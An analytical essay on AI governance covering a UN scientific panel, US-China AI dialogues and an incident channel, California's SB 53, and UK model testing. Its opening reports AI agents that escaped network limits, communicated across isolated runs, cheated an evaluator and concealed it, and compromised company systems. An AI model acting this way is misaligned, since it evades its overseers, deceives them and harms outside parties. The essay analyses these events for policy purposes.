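The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first thematic brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, on 21 September 2026, as world leaders arrived in New York for the General Assembly. It concerned AI agents that OpenAI was training and testing on cybersecurity tasks between May and July. The agents bypassed network restrictions, communicated between test runs that were supposed to be separate, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. They also compromised parts of OpenAI's systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to the brief, no human directed the individual steps. The panel relied on both companies' disclosures and an independent investigation by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models.

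In February, Bengio and colleagues wrote that current systems didn't consistently show such abilities outside the laboratory. Bengio later said in the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026) that all three conditions for losing control had come together "in a real system, not a laboratory".

The panel said the immediate lesson was that basic cybersecurity had been neglected. Its more serious concern was that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they do. It didn't estimate how likely a severe loss of control was, or when one might happen. It described practices from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity as options but didn't recommend any of them.

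Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) object to almost everything about this approach in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*. They argue that the system did what its makers built it to do, since harmful shortcuts are the logical result when a company gives agents a fixed goal, removes the legitimate ways of reaching it and enforces few rules. In their view, the panel shifted blame away from the company by concentrating on the agents' behaviour. They also point out that the brief includes a disclaimer about words such as "cheat" and "try", but later describes agents as willingly making a sacrifice for their group.

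The complaint about language is fair, especially for a text that ministers may read quickly. The rest is less convincing, because the panel named both careless engineering and badly trained agents, and the two explanations are compatible. Better network security would have limited the damage this time, but it wouldn't show how a more capable agent would behave.

### Credibility, legitimacy and speed

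Oweke writes that a panel needs both scientific credibility and political legitimacy, and that the two are in tension. A panel has scientific credibility if its methods are rigorous and it is free to report findings that governments dislike. It has political legitimacy if governments feel that it represents them and understands their circumstances. Too much government involvement damages credibility, but a panel with no connection to governments may produce reports that nobody uses.

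Both are harder to do quickly. An IPCC assessment takes six to seven years and the equivalent biodiversity assessment takes about three, which leaves time for extensive review. The UN's AI panel has one year for each annual report, and its briefs get less scrutiny than those reports.

| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | UN panel on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the experts | An elected bureau, mainly from government nominees | The chair chooses the writers | The Secretary-General recommends them and the General Assembly appoints them |
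| Governments' role in the text | They review drafts and approve the summary | Experts they nominate comment on the draft | No formal role |
| Time between reports | Six to seven years | About a year | One year, with briefs in between |

The AI panels have little choice but to work quickly. One study cited in the UN panel's July report found that the length of certain software tasks AI can complete doubles every four to seven months, which means it grows three to eight times in a year. Even at the slower rate, it would grow more than a thousandfold in six years. The trend may not last that long, but an AI report written on the IPCC's timetable would describe systems that were no longer in use.

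The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed giving governments a larger role without letting them write the findings. It suggested a council of 40 member states alongside a committee of 15 to 20 technical experts and four working groups. The General Assembly did not create the council, so the panel could publish within months, but no government has endorsed its findings.

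The resolution also left the panel to write its own rules, because governments couldn't agree on them. On the day of the vote, Britain's representative urged the members to agree on how they would use evidence and handle differences of opinion, and to publish what they decided. In July, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) complained in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that the panel still hadn't shown how it secured its independence. Without independence, they wrote, the panel would be hard to distinguish from the interest groups already competing for influence. The question is more pressing because four members work mainly for large American technology companies.

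The role of the UN's digital technology office in the secretariat is a little confusing. Oweke writes that governments were unwilling to entrust the secretariat to this office and wanted to draw on several agencies. The United Nations says that the office coordinates the secretariat, with members from two other agencies, and that the secretariat doesn't direct the scientific work. If the panel published rules, outsiders could check that last claim, and it would take the panel very little time.

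### How much evidence should come before regulation

The UN panel describes an "evidence challenge": governments need scientific evidence to govern AI well, but if they wait until the science is settled, they may miss their chance to prevent harm. Evidence on AI arrives late because long-term effects on users take years to study, companies hold much of the data, and tests lose their value once models score almost perfectly on them or can identify them as tests.

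This is close to the "evidence dilemma" in the *International AI Safety Report*, but the report warns about acting too early as well as too late, while the UN panel's short version mentions only acting too late. The similarity isn't independent confirmation, because the two groups share members. Yoshua Bengio chairs the report and co-chairs the panel, and two of the report's senior advisers, Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir, also sit on the panel.

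People who want more evidence before governments regulate argue that rules based on guesses can do harm and are hard to remove. The thresholds for training compute are an example, since developers soon found ways to improve models without crossing them. Broad restrictions could also delay useful systems, such as the eye screening in India. If governments accept speculative scenarios as grounds for regulation, it isn't clear which ones they could reject.

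Those who want earlier action reply that some mistakes can't be undone. Once a developer releases a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, nobody can recall them. A strict demand for evidence also rewards companies for disclosing little, because they hold much of the evidence that would justify regulating them. A lack of alarming test results is weak reassurance if models behave differently when tested.

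In the invented example, waiting for a test that was right 80% of the time was worthwhile only if the wait lost less than 2.52 points. The two sides disagree partly about the size of that loss and partly about whether research will produce a good enough test in time. Global Observatory's *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk* (2025) goes further than either estimate requires by calling global technical consensus a prerequisite for any global commitment on AI harms. The Montreal Protocol is a counterexample, because countries agreed to it before scientists had proved what caused the ozone hole.

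Both sides can support rules that produce evidence, such as incident reporting and independent testing. Such rules impose a relatively small burden if the danger turns out to be small. The European Union will require providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents. Governments can also make "if-then" commitments, in which they or the developers decide in advance what to do if a model shows a particular dangerous ability. This saves time when the evidence arrives, but it depends on tests that can detect the ability.

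Tucker and colleagues would hold companies liable for the harm they cause, which avoids much of the argument because it requires no agreement about catastrophic risk. Liability works better for incidents like the one at Hugging Face, where the victim is easy to identify, than for those where responsibility is spread across developers, deployers and users. It also can't fully compensate for losses larger than a company could pay, a problem the panel raised in its brief.

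### What governments have done with the reports

Ministers have publicly welcomed and discussed these reports, but decisions that the reports changed are much harder to find. British and Indian ministers wrote forewords to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level* (2026) summarises a February 2026 discussion of the report between Singapore's minister Josephine Teo, Bengio and the director of the UK AI Security Institute. None of this shows that the report changed a government's policy. Soon after the September brief, the United States and China agreed to hold their AI dialogue, but the timing alone doesn't show that the brief contributed.

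The reports may matter more to governments with few experts. The UN panel notes that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models, and that 118 countries take no part in the major discussions on governing AI. Officials in these countries now get the same assessment as everyone else, at the same time. That could help them ask better questions of the companies and governments they depend on, although it gives them no access to the models.

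The panel's clearest test yet will come in 2027, when governments review the Global Digital Compact. They will have the panel's second report and any common understandings from the New York dialogue to draw on. The General Assembly may also decide during the review whether to continue the panel's mandate.

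## Unofficial talks between American and Chinese experts

The UN panel can't assess military uses of AI, and the US government voted against the panel. American and Chinese experts have discussed those uses privately since October 2019, when the Brookings Institution and the Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University in Beijing began a track two dialogue. Scientists from both countries have also met since 2023 to discuss losing control of advanced AI. Their governments later agreed on two things the experts had suggested: human control over nuclear weapons and a channel for reporting AI incidents. The governments may have come up with these ideas independently, so the timing is only weak evidence that the talks influenced them.

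### How a track two dialogue works

The Brookings and Tsinghua teams consist of experts on technology and national security, including several former officials, and neither government sends a delegation. Ryan Hass of Brookings handled Xi's previous state visit to the United States, in 2015, while working at the White House. David Edelman, now at MIT, also worked in government and took part for years in a UN expert group on cybersecurity. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, led the Chinese side in the early years.

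According to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, the meetings take place in neutral countries, with funding from two private organisations, the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation. Private money makes it easier for both governments to distance themselves from the talks.

Suppose an American participant suggests that neither country should let an AI system decide to launch a nuclear weapon. The Chinese participants reply that one term in the proposal would cause trouble in Beijing. Back home, each team describes the conversation to officials it knows, who may object, ask for a change or show no interest. Some months later the teams discuss the proposal again, knowing better what each government would accept. If a newspaper reports the proposal in the meantime, both governments can truthfully say they never made it.

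In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), a podcast he recorded with Hass, Edelman says the talks explore ideas rather than policies, and officials can then take up some of them or walk away. He calls this "total deniability". People in government seldom have time for 100 hours of dialogue or a 50-page study of one question, so they rely on outsiders who do. He says these outsiders may bring better ideas, but he doesn't claim they have better access to the other side than diplomats.

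Deniability also makes the results hard to check. If officials can deny that a meeting influenced them, the organisers can't easily prove that it did.

### Brookings and Tsinghua

The two teams held their ninth meeting in Munich in February 2024 and had held 14 by June 2026. The dialogue continued through a pandemic and two changes of American president. Hass describes its progress as jagged, with some meetings seeming to achieve nothing and others achieving a good deal.

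By the spring of 2024, the teams had agreed on three points. AI-enabled weapons should comply with international law, particularly the rules that armies may attack only military targets and must not cause civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain. People should have appropriate oversight or control of these weapons. People, not AI systems, must also control the final decision to use nuclear weapons and take responsibility for it.

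The teams also found they needed a glossary, which they published in August 2024. Its first six entries covered terms such as "autonomous weapons systems", "lethality" and "human-machine interaction". The teams compared definitions that each government's agencies had already published, rather than trying to negotiate common ones.

The American military calls a weapon autonomous if, once switched on, it can select and attack targets without further human action. In a 2018 paper for UN talks, China described a weapon that has no human involvement at any stage, can't be stopped once it has started, and learns to do things its makers didn't expect. Hardly any army would want such a weapon, so if both governments promised never to use autonomous weapons, China would give up almost nothing under its own definition. The glossary doesn't resolve this difference, but a negotiator who had read it would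 notice the problem before signing.

### Did the dialogue prepare the nuclear statement of 2024?

On 16 November 2024, at a meeting in Lima, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The organisers of the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue claim to have helped prepare this statement. They had reached the same conclusion earlier, and Brookings reported it before the first official talks on AI in May 2024. Brookings also explained that one reason the teams had worked discreetly was to help the two governments gain the confidence to deal with each other directly.

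Good evidence that the experts had influence would show that at least one government adopted the position after they did. It would also show how their work reached the government, such as through a briefing note or a meeting with the officials who drafted the statement. Preferably, an official on each side would remember using the work. It is hardest to show that the governments wouldn't have agreed anyway.

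The timing is weak evidence that unofficial talks changed American policy. The United States' 2022 review of nuclear policy promised to keep a human "in the loop" for decisions to use nuclear weapons, and Britain and France made similar commitments that year. In May 2024 a State Department official publicly invited China and Russia to do the same. So the Americans in Lima were asking for something their government already wanted.

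The argument that unofficial talks influenced government policy is stronger for China than for the United States. In September 2024 about 60 countries, including the United States, endorsed a document at a summit in Seoul that called for human control over the use of nuclear weapons. China attended but did not endorse it. Two months later Xi accepted a similar principle. The Tsinghua team had been discussing the principle for years and had members who knew Chinese officials, so the talks could plausibly have influenced his decision. A Chinese official's account of what changed between September and November would be better evidence than any number of recollections from the participants. Historians of the ABM Treaty have the same difficulty explaining Soviet decisions.

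Other explanations fit the facts about as well. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, a newsletter article on Chinese AI policy, credits the agreement to the official talks of May 2024. Hass thinks those talks went very badly, but a bad first meeting can still put a subject on the agenda for later ones. China may also have objected to the Seoul document because of who organised it, and preferred a joint statement by two presidents as equals.

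The promise was also easy to make, because neither leader wanted to leave that decision to a machine and nobody proposed a way to check compliance. Biden had about two months left in office and few other things he could still agree on with China.

The dialogue probably made the statement a little easier to reach, because each side learned in advance that the other could accept the principle. The two presidents might well have made the same statement without it.

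The statement still allows AI in the systems that warn of an attack or advise commanders, and experts have since suggested how to build on it. Sun Chenghao, also at Tsinghua, considers a total ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic. He wants the two countries to agree on red lines (uses of AI that states would never allow) and to work out detailed ways of assessing the risks. He would also bring in Britain, France and Russia.

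### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

The International Dialogues on AI Safety rely on publicity, unlike the Brookings and Tsinghua teams, which publish little. A few dozen scientists and policy experts, mostly Chinese and Western, meet for several days and then sign a public statement. Bengio, the British computer scientist Stuart Russell and two Chinese colleagues, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, convened the first meeting near Oxford in 2023.

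| Meeting | What the participants asked for | Closest official action |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford, October 2023 | Registration of models above a set level of capability; at least a third of developers' AI research budgets for safety | The EU's AI Act requires developers to report very large training runs, but governments were already negotiating it |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Red lines against AI that copies or improves itself without human approval, seeks power, helps to make weapons of mass destruction, carries out serious cyberattacks by itself or deceives its makers about any of this | In May 2024, 27 countries and the EU agreed to work on thresholds for severe AI risks; China did not sign |
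| Venice, September 2024 | Emergency plans for AI disasters, an international body to coordinate them, and funds for research on safety and verification | China's 2025 emergency plan covers AI incidents; the United States and China agreed on an incident channel in 2026 |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Evidence of safety from developers before they release powerful models; red lines that other countries can verify | American officials put testing before release on their agenda for the November 2026 talks with China |

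The measures in the right-hand column resemble the experts' proposals, but that doesn't show that the proposals influenced them. Most of these measures have an obvious origin elsewhere, and governments largely ignored the most specific request, the spending target. The Venice proposal has the strongest claim to influence, since the incident channel is a small part of what its signatories wanted. But they asked for many countries to take part and for an institution with some staff.

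The red lines show why governments can welcome such statements more easily than they can adopt them. A minister can agree that no AI system should seek power, but an inspector would need to know how much computing power or money a system may acquire before it counts as seeking power, and which test would detect it. The Shanghai participants recognised this when they asked for red lines that could be verified, although researchers are still developing the tools to verify them.

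The meetings may have done more to answer the common argument that Chinese experts don't take these dangers seriously. Eminent Chinese scientists had signed statements saying that they did. Xiao Qian, deputy director of the Tsinghua centre, says in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026) that expert groups like this one already discuss many of the technical questions, and that the main obstacles to official progress are political. She takes part in the dialogue with Brookings, so she has seen both the technical agreement and the obstacles.

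### From the Geneva talks to a proposal

In San Francisco in November 2023, Biden and Xi agreed to start official talks on AI, and their teams met in Geneva the following May. Fudan University traces the current dialogue back to these meetings. The Americans wanted to discuss dangerous uses of AI. The Chinese also complained about American restrictions on their technology. Hass calls the Geneva meeting "shambolic" and says that neither government had done the diplomatic work beforehand, so they arrived expecting to discuss and achieve different things. The two governments did not hold another round for two years.

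When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi agreed to try again to hold government talks on AI. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes the Chinese foreign ministry on the need to promote AI as well as govern it, but the ministry gave no agenda. Bessent expected talks within four to eight weeks on keeping powerful models away from terrorists and criminals. In July, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) reported a September date for the talks.

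Researchers used the gap to suggest topics for the talks. On 12 May, the day before Trump's visit began, Xiao had already called for a way to communicate about AI incidents. Soon after the visit, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, published a provisional design by Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh, *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*.

They define an incident as a single event in which an AI system malfunctions, behaves unexpectedly or falls into the wrong hands, endangering life or property badly enough to need an urgent, large-scale response. Thieves might steal a leading model and spread it around the world, for example, or a hijacked AI system might attack power grids in several countries. Gradual problems, such as a model that slowly gets less reliable, don't count.

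The two countries already have a presidential hotline and a defence telephone link, but the defence link needs 48 hours' notice to set up a call. The officials at either end may also not understand what they are hearing. Elmgren and Koh therefore want a separate channel with technical staff, which would work roughly as follows:

- Only the United States and China take part, at least to begin with.
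- Either side may send a warning, but neither has to, and a warning creates no further obligations.
- The channel carries technical facts. It is not for accusations, intelligence or arguments about AI policy.
- Staff use it regularly when nothing is wrong, so that they know one another and notice if it stops working.
- Civilian agencies run it, because China tends to cut military contacts first when relations are bad.

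On the American side, they suggest the State Department, which already runs the American end of a nuclear risk reduction centre, with help from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government body that tests leading models. On the Chinese side, the foreign ministry could work with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the main AI regulator.

A later IAPS report, by Elmgren and Sarah Godek, proposed making the channel part of a standing dialogue. Officials would first agree on definitions, then exchange information routinely, set procedures for warnings and review each incident. This version would have military as well as civilian subgroups, with people from industry. Including the armed forces makes the dialogue easier to disrupt, but a channel without them would be of little use if an accident involved an armed drone.

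### What the governments agreed in September and November 2026

American and Chinese officials discussed AI during trade consultations shortly before Xi's visit to Washington, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). SecurityWeek's *US Proposes AI Incident Alert System in Talks With China, Bessent Says* (2026) reported that the American side proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. After the summit, both governments announced a dialogue and an incident channel.

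The published text is very short. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the White House as saying that the two countries "agreed to establish a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". "SI" stands for "super intelligence", which Trump prefers to "artificial intelligence". The White House said that both sides had agreed to use his term, but the Chinese foreign ministry called the talks the China-U.S. AI Dialogue. This difference in terms supports the case for a glossary.

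| Question | Elmgren and Koh's proposal | Agreement as announced |
|---|---|---|
| Who takes part? | The United States and China | The same |
| What counts as an incident? | A sudden event that endangers life or property and needs a large-scale response | "SI incidents", with no definition |
| Who runs the channel? | Foreign ministries, supported by civilian technical agencies | Not announced |
| Must a government send a warning? | No | Not stated; Bessent said that either side could send one |
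| What happens after a warning? | One of three procedures, depending on the incident | Not announced |
| Do staff stay in regular contact? | Yes, through the channel itself | The governments planned another round of the wider dialogue by November |

The announcement matches the broad idea but omits nearly all the details needed to make it work. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that neither government had said who would staff the channel or what would count as an incident. Berkowitz had noted in September that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the two sides to use the channel.

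Two events from that summer show why the definition matters. In June, during an internal exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service. The company found no evidence that the model had accessed records tied to individual patients. If the service had been Chinese, a warning from Washington could have prevented a serious misunderstanding, but the event would probably have been too minor to report under Elmgren and Koh's definition. The same goes for the incident at Hugging Face, which Xiao says engineers contained with help from a Chinese model made by Z.ai. A lower threshold would cover events like these, but it would also lead to more warnings, each of which might embarrass a company or reveal something about its systems.

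IAPS's design was probably not the source of the agreement. Several Chinese scholars had called for incident reporting by mid-May, and a hotline is the first thing many people would suggest for two nuclear powers that distrust each other. The agreement also differs from the design. IAPS suggested that diplomats should lead, but the Treasury secretary did most of the work on the American side, during trade talks. Officials may still have read the proposal, and it will be more useful now that somebody has to fill in the right-hand column of the table.

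The Straits Times reported that, before the November summit in Shenzhen, Bessent expected the two sides to share methods for testing models and to set up the channel. China's public summary listed no such topics. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes a warm meeting of about an hour on 19 November. Two days earlier, the governments had still not announced a separate date for the next round of the AI dialogue, so the summit itself may have been the promised exchange.

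The main result Bessent reported was the agreement on human involvement in military decisions. In his words, "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (AsiaOne). Elsewhere in the interview he spoke of "any military decisions", so it is unclear whether the promise covers smaller operations. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) quotes a broader call from Xi for more communication about AI's security risks and for AI that always remains under human control.

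This again resembles a conclusion the Brookings and Tsinghua teams had reached by 2024, and again the principle is easy to agree to until someone defines it. A person who approves a list of targets drawn up by an AI system is involved, and so is one who presses a button a few seconds after a warning. In his reported account of the summit, Bessent did not mention testing methods or say whether the incident channel was ready. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

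### What sceptics say

Sceptics can reasonably ask why China would answer a new line when it has left existing ones unanswered. Elmgren and Koh, who support the new line, list four examples. China did not answer calls on the presidential hotline after American aircraft bombed its embassy in Belgrade in 1999, or after an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan in 2001. It also left the defence line unused during Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in 2022 and when a Chinese balloon crossed the United States in 2023.

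The reply is that these were all confrontations between the two governments, whereas the AI channel would deal with dangers to both, such as a stolen model. Regular use and civilian staff would also help. This is fairly convincing for terrorists and thieves, because China would want to hear about them, but less so for the accidents that worry people most. If an American AI agent damaged a Chinese power station, officials in Beijing would have to decide whether it was an accident or an attack, and until they knew, they might treat the call from Washington as a cover story.

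A warning would be more believable if Chinese engineers could check part of it, for example by finding the agent's code where the Americans said it would be. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggests starting with technical information that reveals nothing sensitive, according to EconoTimes. Practice with small incidents would show each side whether it could trust the other's information.

Another objection is that China will demand concessions for its cooperation. Elmgren and Koh acknowledge that it has done so in return for joining earlier mechanisms, and many Americans expect it to ask for advanced chips. They answer that neither government can demand much for a channel that both want. By 2026, Anthropic's Mythos model had made the Trump administration more worried about AI risks, and Xi had begun to warn of "technological loss of control". If one side becomes much less worried than the other, it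 could demand more.

The Shenzhen summit was a small test of whether China would make its participation in talks depend on access to chips. Xiao had advised both governments not to impose new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a dialogue. Three days before the leaders met, the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on Chinese access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. Xi met Trump anyway, and the most advanced chip China could buy under licence stayed the same. But China had other reasons to keep talking this time, including a trade truce due to expire on 10 January. The agreement on military AI also required no immediate sacrifice, and China might bargain harder over inspections.

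Chinese experts have a similar worry. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University wrote in May that China would not accept rules for assessing risk that the United States had defined alone. She also warned against using AI security as an excuse to restrict civilian AI, open models or the movement of researchers. She might see an American proposal to share testing methods as an attempt to set the standard.

Sceptics say that the experts in these dialogues can't deliver anything. Edelman agrees that they are not the government, but replies that this lets them try out ideas. His answer works for a principle such as human control of nuclear weapons, which a president can adopt in one sentence. It works less well for an incident channel, which needs people on duty who can quickly get facts from a company and are allowed to pass them to a foreign government.

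Companies, universities and specialist groups know the most about what advanced AI might do, while governments have the power to act in a crisis. Xiao calls this the "expertise-authority gap". She suggests starting with named emergency contacts in the relevant agencies, which could develop into something more formal. She also wants to protect the experts' own meetings. Chinese and American researchers now have fewer chances to meet, she writes, and some worry that attending could make it harder to travel later. If researchers stop going, officials will have fewer people to ask when they receive a warning they don't understand.

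## Advising from inside government and campaigning from outside

Most researchers who want to change policy focus on one government, usually their own, rather than the two that experts in unofficial talks have to think about. Some researchers advise from inside, by writing a report that a governor requested, testing models for ministers or briefing an official in private. Others campaign in public, through open letters, the press and meetings with legislators. Insiders sometimes see their ideas written into law, but they often have to leave out whatever officials won't consider. Campaigners can say what they believe, though officials may treat them as just another lobby.

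### California's two AI bills

In 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener that covered only the most expensive AI models. Its sponsors were campaign groups, including the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco research organisation. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down completely, and hire an outside auditor every year. The bill would also have banned them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or of at least $500 million in damage.

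Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's AI safety bill, SB 1047, on 29 September 2024. He wrote in his veto message that the bill could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous as the large ones it covered. He wanted rules based on evidence and asked three experts for help: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former judge who heads the Carnegie Endowment.

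*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which a working group published in June 2025, took no position on any bill. It mainly argued that companies should disclose more and that outsiders should be able to check those disclosures. One of its historical cases was the tobacco industry, which had hidden its own research on the harms of smoking.

Wiener's new bill, SB 53, was already before the legislature, but it dealt only with whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. In July, a few weeks after the report came out, he added requirements to publish safety plans and report incidents, which he said he based on the working group's recommendations. Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after his veto.

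| Working group's recommendation | SB 1047 (vetoed, 2024) | SB 53 (signed, 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Companies should disclose their safety practices and tests | A published safety plan | A published safety plan, and a report with each new model |
| Outsiders should assess the risks | A yearly independent audit | No audit; companies say how far they used outside evaluators |
| Independent researchers should have legal protection when they test models | Nothing | Nothing |
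| The law should protect whistleblowers | Employees, contractors and unpaid advisers | Only employees whose job is to manage the most serious risks |
| Companies should report harmful incidents | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger |
| Officials should be able to update the thresholds | 10²⁶ training calculations and a cost of $100 million; an agency could change these from 2027 | 10²⁶ calculations, with most duties only for companies earning over $500 million a year; an agency can suggest changes |

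Wiener's July version of SB 53 required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed this requirement before the bill passed in September. The working group had also wanted companies to disclose how they get their training data and what happens once people use a model, but SB 53 requires neither. It also omits SB 1047's ban on unreasonably risky releases. For a first violation that caused serious harm, SB 1047 would have allowed a fine of up to 10% of the computing cost of training, or $10 million for the cheapest model it covered. SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation.

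Most of what survived in SB 53 was already in SB 1047 before the working group existed, so the experts didn't invent it. They also can't have won Newsom over by answering his main objection, that SB 1047 covered only the largest models, because SB 53 does too. A simpler explanation is that SB 53 required much less of companies. Anthropic endorsed it, and Newsom, who had asked for evidence, could now point to a report by people he had chosen. The report made a real contribution, which can be dated because the July amendments followed it so closely. The tradeoff was that the working group took no position on the ban, which SB 1047's sponsors cared about most.

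### Test results for ministers

A working group has to rely largely on what others have published, but an AI security institute can produce new evidence because companies let its staff test models that outsiders can't examine. Britain's AI Security Institute reports in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that it had studied more than 30 leading systems in about two years. According to a government press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025), it has the largest testing team of any government-backed AI body.

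Some of the AI Security Institute's tests use a cyber range, a simulated company network that a model tries to break into. An earlier range had 32 steps. The institute found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all of them, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts, and that it completed 22 steps on average.

The AI Security Institute then built a much harder network called Zero Energy. Security specialists had reviewed the design, and nobody had planted a way in, so a model had to find its own. The institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), published on 1 December, covers three OpenAI models. EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts, GPT-6 Astra succeeded 11 times before an unrelated fault stopped the twelfth run, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.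 The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The institute had expected the test to remain unbeaten "for a lot longer", according to Shanklin's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026).

Twelve successes in 12 attempts are unlikely to be luck, since a model with a true success rate below about 78% on this network would manage that less than one time in 20. The test conditions are a bigger limitation. The institute had switched off the safeguards that OpenAI puts on the public version, no security team was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start. The result is therefore more relevant to what might happen if somebody stole the model or found a way round its safeguards, and a minister can't conclude from it that any subscriber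 could now rob a bank.

The institute's testing also gave the government an independent check on OpenAI's claim about its own model. OpenAI rates a model's cyber abilities as "Critical" if, for example, it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. Before releasing Astra, the company said it could not rule out a Critical rating. The institute concluded that its results supported that rating.

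Britain's National Cyber Security Centre published practical advice based on the finding the same day, whereas an international panel would need months to do so. Its blog post, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), told organisations to expose less of their equipment to the internet and to fix known flaws within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026).

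It is too early to say what ministers will do with the institute's December results. On 12 October they had announced a package of measures, described in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). They said they would consider rules for reporting serious AI incidents and near misses, and prepare for emergencies involving AI agents. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, asked companies, but did not order them, not to release systems whose risks they could not adequately control. The December results can't have prompted these measures, because the institute was still testing the newest models when they were announced. Its earlier tests may have helped prompt them. A government case study, *When AI Leaves the Lab*, cites those tests in explaining why officials began using AI to look for weaknesses in government systems. Two pilots have helped to find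 and fix more than 1,000 such weaknesses.

The institute's staff give up their freedom to campaign in exchange for this access. They can tell a minister that a model breaks into well-defended networks, but as civil servants they can't go to the newspapers and demand a ban if the minister does nothing. They also need companies to hand over models with the safeguards off, and a company may be slower to do that for people who have just embarrassed it. The December result matched OpenAI's own rating, so it didn't test whether this happens.

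### Private advice in Paris

Researchers outside government can also work as insiders if officials trust them. The French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) mostly works this way. Its co-founder Charbel-Raphael writes in *The invisible side of AI governance* (2026) that 70% of its work is private, such as a memo or letter written for a single policymaker.

In France, Charbel-Raphael would rather brief the two or three advisers who matter than try to persuade a parliament. He argues that this suits the country because the people who decide AI policy sit in the president's office, the prime minister's office and a few ministries. Each minister has a cabinet, a small staff of personal advisers. *Ministerial Cabinets* (Achin and Dulong, 2022) traces these offices back to the private secretariats of the early nineteenth century and describes their role as opaque. Charbel-Raphael thinks legislators are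 a better target in Britain, where prime ministers come from parliament and members can put pressure on them. He has no experience of the United States, but singles out Wiener as a legislator who made a large difference in getting SB 53 passed.

He began with what he calls the "bazooka", arriving with urgent talking points and delivering all of them. That can work on one legislator among hundreds, but it can ruin a relationship with one of three advisers who all know each other. He now tries to be useful first. He asks what the official is working on that month and sends a short note about it, even if the subject isn't his own main concern. Weeks or months later, the official may call to ask him about the risks he does care about.

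He credits this approach with two results that others could check. CeSIA helped add questions about whistleblower protection and intolerable levels of risk to a questionnaire that the G7 countries' Hiroshima AI Process sends to leading developers. It also drafted a section on dangerous AI behaviour for a UNESCO working group, whose draft report had covered only dangerous uses. Both results come from international bodies, and he names no decision by a French ministry that CeSIA changed. He also lists a dozen or so larger successes of private work, such as persuading the former British prime minister Rishi Sunak to take AI risk seriously. After a reader objected, he added that CeSIA had not been present for the vast majority of them.

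Private advice is hard to evaluate, even for the people who give it. Outsiders can't criticise a private memo, so its author may never learn that it was bad. Advisers can also lose access after an election. An adviser who wants to be quoted in official documents learns to write what officials already find acceptable, so if a government adopts the adviser's wording, that may only show that the adviser has adapted to the government. Gabriel Alfour of the campaign group ControlAI makes this last objection, and Charbel-Raphael takes it seriously.

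*The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026) describes how organisations have avoided discussing AI risks. About ten organisations, most of which had publicly called for limits on dangerous AI, wrote a joint submission to an international consultation that named no specific risk, not even cyberattacks. They feared that an official who disagreed about one risk would stop reading. CeSIA hesitated for two weeks, then sent its own version. It had also removed the page about risks from its website to look more institutional, which the essay describes as a mistake.

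### The call for red lines

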